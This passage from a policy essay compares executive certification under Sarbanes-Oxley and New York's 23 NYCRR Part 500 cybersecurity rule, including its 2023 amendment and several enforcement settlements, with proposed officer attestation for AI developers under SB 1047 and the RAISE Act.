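The stock-market studies are therefore hard to apply to AI. They suggest that a signature is most informative when outsiders can see least, and AI developers are at least as opaque as banks, so on that evidence an AI executive's signature should be unusually valuable. However, investors in 2002 presumably believed the banks' executives partly because auditors and the Federal Reserve had checked the same figures. An unaudited statement about a model's safety would be less credible, even if the public wanted it more.

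Section 304 would be difficult to copy for a similar reason. It depends on companies publicly correcting their old accounts, and California and New York do not require comparable corrections from AI developers, so no event would trigger the repayment of a bonus. A legislature could create a trigger by requiring corrections, which would also give researchers something to count. They would need that to learn whether the signatures were working.

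Sub-certifications might work better in an AI company than in a conglomerate. The staff who test a model's most dangerous capabilities may number only a few dozen, and the chief technology officer can talk to them directly. Warnings pass through fewer layers of management, so they are less likely to get lost, and an officer who claims that nobody told her is less believable.

The switch to real earnings management points to a particular risk for AI law. When companies could no longer manipulate their accounts so easily, they changed how they ran the business to get the earnings figures they wanted. An AI developer could adapt much more easily, because it writes the framework that its officer would be attesting to. Requiring an officer to attest to compliance would therefore give the developer a reason to weaken the framework, unless the law also sets a minimum for what the framework must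 contain.

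## New York's annual cybersecurity certification

New York's cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR Part 500, is the closest working example of what SB 1047 proposed, because it has required companies to certify their technical safeguards every year since 2018. The rule took effect in March 2017 and covers banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and other firms regulated by the state's Department of Financial Services, which will also administer the RAISE Act. These firms must control access to their systems, assess their risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Each year, they must also tell the department in writing whether they complied with the rule during the previous calendar year.

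Like Sarbanes-Oxley, New York's rule makes senior people vouch for work that others do. Much of that work consists of computer settings, so it is closer than financial reporting to what an AI developer's officer would have to vouch for.

### From full compliance to material compliance

NYDFS's original form, the *Certification of Compliance*, let either the board or a senior officer certify. The signer stated that they had reviewed documents "as necessary" and that, to the best of their knowledge, the company's cybersecurity programme complied. The form expressly allowed signers to rely on certifications from employees and outside vendors as part of this review.

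JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that a company that discovered any failure to comply could not certify for that year, even if the failure was minor or quickly fixed. The rule gave such a company no other form to file. It also required companies to document any systems that needed material improvement and keep that record for inspection, according to the copy of the 2017 text published by the software vendor Proteus Cyber. A careful company could therefore certify full compliance while keeping a record of its weaknesses.

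The department rewrote the requirement in November 2023.

| | 2017 rule | 2023 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The board or a senior officer | The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer |
| What they certify | The programme complied, to the best of their knowledge | The company materially complied |
| What it must rest on | A review of documents "as necessary" | Data and documentation sufficient to determine and demonstrate material compliance |
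| Filing for a company that fell short | None | Acknowledgment of noncompliance |
| How long the company keeps the records | Five years | Five years |

A chief information security officer runs a company's cyber defences but often does not control the budget for them. Suppose an insurer's security chief knows that half the staff can log in with only a password. Under the 2017 rule, the board could have certified compliance without her. Now the chief executive needs her signature whether the company certifies compliance or acknowledges noncompliance, so he cannot make a valid filing without dealing with her objection. He must also sign, which makes it harder for him to blame her later for a system he refused to pay for.

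The second signature adds nothing when one person does both jobs. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, a guide from a trade association of insurance agencies, tells anyone in that position to sign in both spaces. Most of the association's members have no security chief. The 92 percent that qualify for an exemption from parts of the rule certify only the parts that apply to them.

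The new documentation standard is probably the more important change. Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail* quotes the requirement that a certification rest on documentation sufficient "to accurately determine and demonstrate" material compliance. An executive who correctly guesses that the company complied has still not met that requirement. The company keeps the documents rather than sending them to the department, whereas SB 1047's signing officer would have had to list her documentation in the statement itself.

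The word "materially" lets companies sign truthfully despite small lapses. Under the amended rule, a material failure to comply with any section for 24 hours is a violation, according to the text on myctrl.tools (*500.20(b)(2)*). But JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again* notes that the department has said a company with such a violation may still be able to certify material compliance. An insurer whose login checks failed for two days might therefore have broken the rule and still be able to certify the year truthfully. The two signers have to judge how long the failure could last before the certificate became false.

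### Certificates that turned out to be untrue

The department usually settles cybersecurity cases through consent orders, in which a company agrees to pay a penalty and often to fix its systems. Several of these orders involve companies that had certified compliance.

Residential Mortgage Services, a lender based in Maine, certified that it had complied in 2019. According to Regulation Tomorrow, it filed the certificate while the department was conducting a routine examination covering the same year. The examination uncovered an email breach that the company had never fully investigated. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* reports that an employee approved a request for remote access to her email account, although she knew she was not trying to log in. The company blocked the intruder but took no further action.

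Her account gave access to borrowers' social security and bank account numbers, and the department called the failure to inquire further "egregious", according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Issues Second Enforcement Action Under Cyber Rules* (2021). The company also failed to notify the department within 72 hours, as required, and to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. Either failure made a certificate of full compliance untrue. In March 2021 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million.

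The signer probably never learned what the IT staff had done about the breach, or did not realise that it mattered. Someone who knew the certificate was false would hardly have filed it while examiners were going through the same year's records.

National Securities Corporation, which held a New York insurance licence, settled a month later for $3 million. Clifford Chance's *DFS fines Insurance Company $3 Million for Unreported Data Breaches* (2021) reports that the department's investigation found four incidents between 2018 and 2020, all probably caused by phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving them access. The company had reported two of them to other regulators but not to the department, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Two Settlements Show NYDFS' Hidden Power to Use Other States' Breach Laws* (2021).

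The department charged the company with falsely certifying compliance for 2018. Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties* attributes the charge to the unreported incidents and to the company's failure to comply with the rule on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Of the two incidents, only the one from April 2018 can have made the 2018 certificate untrue, because the other took place in March 2019. The company also had to give the department a new incident response plan and risk assessment.

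The August 2025 order against Healthplex, a dental benefits company, covered more years. Healthplex learned in November 2021 that a phishing attack had compromised an employee's email account but did not notify the department until April 2022, according to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*. The company also had no policy for deleting old data, so the account held more sensitive email than it should have. The department concluded that Healthplex's certificates for 2018 to 2021 were improper, according to Pillsbury and the National Law Review, though Steptoe also includes 2017. Healthplex agreed to pay $2 million and hire an outside auditor to check its multi-factor authentication.

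A single breach thus exposed several years of untrue certificates. The certificates alone would not have alerted anyone, because the 2017 form stated a conclusion without details to check. In all three cases, the department found the underlying failure before it questioned the certificate.

The companies paid in all three cases. The law firms that described the settlements mention no penalty for the signers and no dispute over what they knew, although signers in those years certified compliance only to the best of their knowledge. The department seems to have reasoned that each certificate was improper because the company had not complied. That reasoning makes cases much easier to bring than perjury prosecutions. A company might have argued in court that an honest signer's statement was literally true, but none of the three did so.

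The penalty for an untrue certificate is hard to isolate because each settlement sets one sum for several violations. The department also does not always add a certification charge. Delta Dental agreed in April 2026 to pay $2.25 million over a 2023 breach that it took about five months to report. Hunton's *Delta Dental Agrees to $2.25 Million Settlement with NYDFS* lists charges over data retention, late notice and incident planning, but none over a certificate. Delta Dental may have acknowledged its failures in its filing, or the department may have thought that a certification charge would add little. Pillsbury reports that the order barred the company from passing the penalty on to an insurer or claiming a tax deduction for it.

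In November, Rocket Mortgage and Nationstar Mortgage agreed to pay $6.75 million, the largest of the 2026 settlements, over allegations of late reporting and poor protection of customers' data (Appel, 2026, *Rocket Mortgage pays $6.75M to NYDFS over alleged cybersecurity lapses*). *Rocket Mortgage Fined $6.7M By NYDFS Over Cyber Lapses* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that part of the case concerned a data breach at a company Rocket had acquired. Acquisitions show a weakness of penalties that fall only on companies. If a breach happened before the purchase, the new owners may pay for it after the executives who signed the old filings have left.

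### Admitting noncompliance

A company that did not materially comply can now file an acknowledgment instead, signed by the same two executives. According to Big I New York, it must name every section of the rule that it failed to meet and describe how serious each failure was. It must also confirm that it has fixed the problems or give a timeline for fixing them.

This helps honest signers most. Before the amendment, a security chief who knew of a gap could only help prepare a false certificate or leave the company without a filing, which was also a violation. Now she can sign a truthful filing, which also records that she raised the problem. The timeline also gives the department a date to check. If the insurer promises to secure its logins by September and repeats that promise the following April, the department can see that it missed the deadline.

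The option does less to sway an executive who is willing to lie, because a company that files an acknowledgment gives the regulator a signed list of its violations. Suppose an insurer expects an acknowledgment to cost it $200,000 in penalties and closer supervision. A false certificate would cost nothing if undetected and, say, $3 million if the department found out. On money alone, lying is the better choice unless the chance of discovery is above about 7 percent. The actual threshold would be higher, because part of any settlement is for the underlying violations, which an honest company might have to pay for too.

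The department can improve these odds by being lenient with companies that acknowledge problems and examining more of those that certify compliance. It can also punish false certificates more severely than before, since a company can no longer argue that it had no truthful form to file. If the department instead used acknowledgments mainly as a list of companies to fine, it would teach executives to interpret "materially" in their own favor.

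There seem to be no published figures on how many companies choose the acknowledgment. The department reminded companies of both options in February 2025, according to Orrick's *NYDFS reminds covered entities to submit notifications by April 15* (2025). A count would be useful, but it would not show how many of the companies that certified had actually complied. The department could find out by examining a random sample of them and publishing how many should not have certified. It already has the power to examine these companies, and they must keep the supporting documents for five years.

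### How much an AI law could copy

An examiner can test much of what New York's executives certify, such as whether a login requires a second proof of identity. *DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (Vullo, 2018), a December 2018 memo to chief executives from the then head of the department, lists a cybersecurity policy and effective limits on access among the rule's core requirements. An insurer cannot delete multi-factor authentication from Part 500, but an AI developer largely writes its own framework, so Acme, the fictional developer in earlier examples, could delete a difficult test from it.

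The contrast is only partial, because Part 500 also makes each company assess its own risks and design a programme to address them. Experts could disagree about whether an assessment is good enough, as they could about an AI developer's safety plan. The department still enforces this part of the rule. In August 2026 a money transmitter agreed to pay $250,000 after a ransomware attack, although it had reported the attack on time and assessed its risks every year. The department alleged that the assessment did not sufficiently consider the company's own cybersecurity risks, according to the National Law Review's *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter*.

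Attestation can still be useful when companies write their own plans, provided that the regulator can reject inadequate ones. New York's Department of Financial Services has that power over financial companies' cybersecurity plans, but the state AI laws leave most of a framework's content to the developer.

A good risk assessment can go out of date before anyone signs the certificate. The department has told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models can require an updated assessment, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. A bank that assessed its risks in January might have to do so again in June to truthfully certify its compliance for the year. AI developers would face this problem more often because their own new models change the risk.

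False statements about AI testing would also be harder to discover. A data breach has victims, and companies often have to report it to several states, so the department has several ways to learn of it. If Acme stops a safety test early and nothing goes wrong, nobody outside the company might ever find out. Residential Mortgage Services is the more relevant precedent because the department found that breach through a routine examination, without waiting for a report.

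However, some of what AI developers do is ordinary cybersecurity, and a law could copy Part 500 almost directly for that work. Ruth Adler, Acme's fictional chief technology officer, could certify that every account with access to the model's weights uses multi-factor authentication, and an examiner could check this in an afternoon. The certification would be worth requiring even if nobody could agree on how to test the model for dangerous abilities, because attackers who stole the weights could run the model without Acme's safeguards.

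The acknowledgment would also be easy to copy. SB 1047 had no equivalent. With one, Adler could have written that the tenth test stopped early and that Acme would rerun it by March 1. But a plan to fix the problem is less useful for an AI model than for an insurer's logins. If Acme has already published the weights for anyone to download, the rerun may show that the model is dangerous when Acme can no longer withdraw it.
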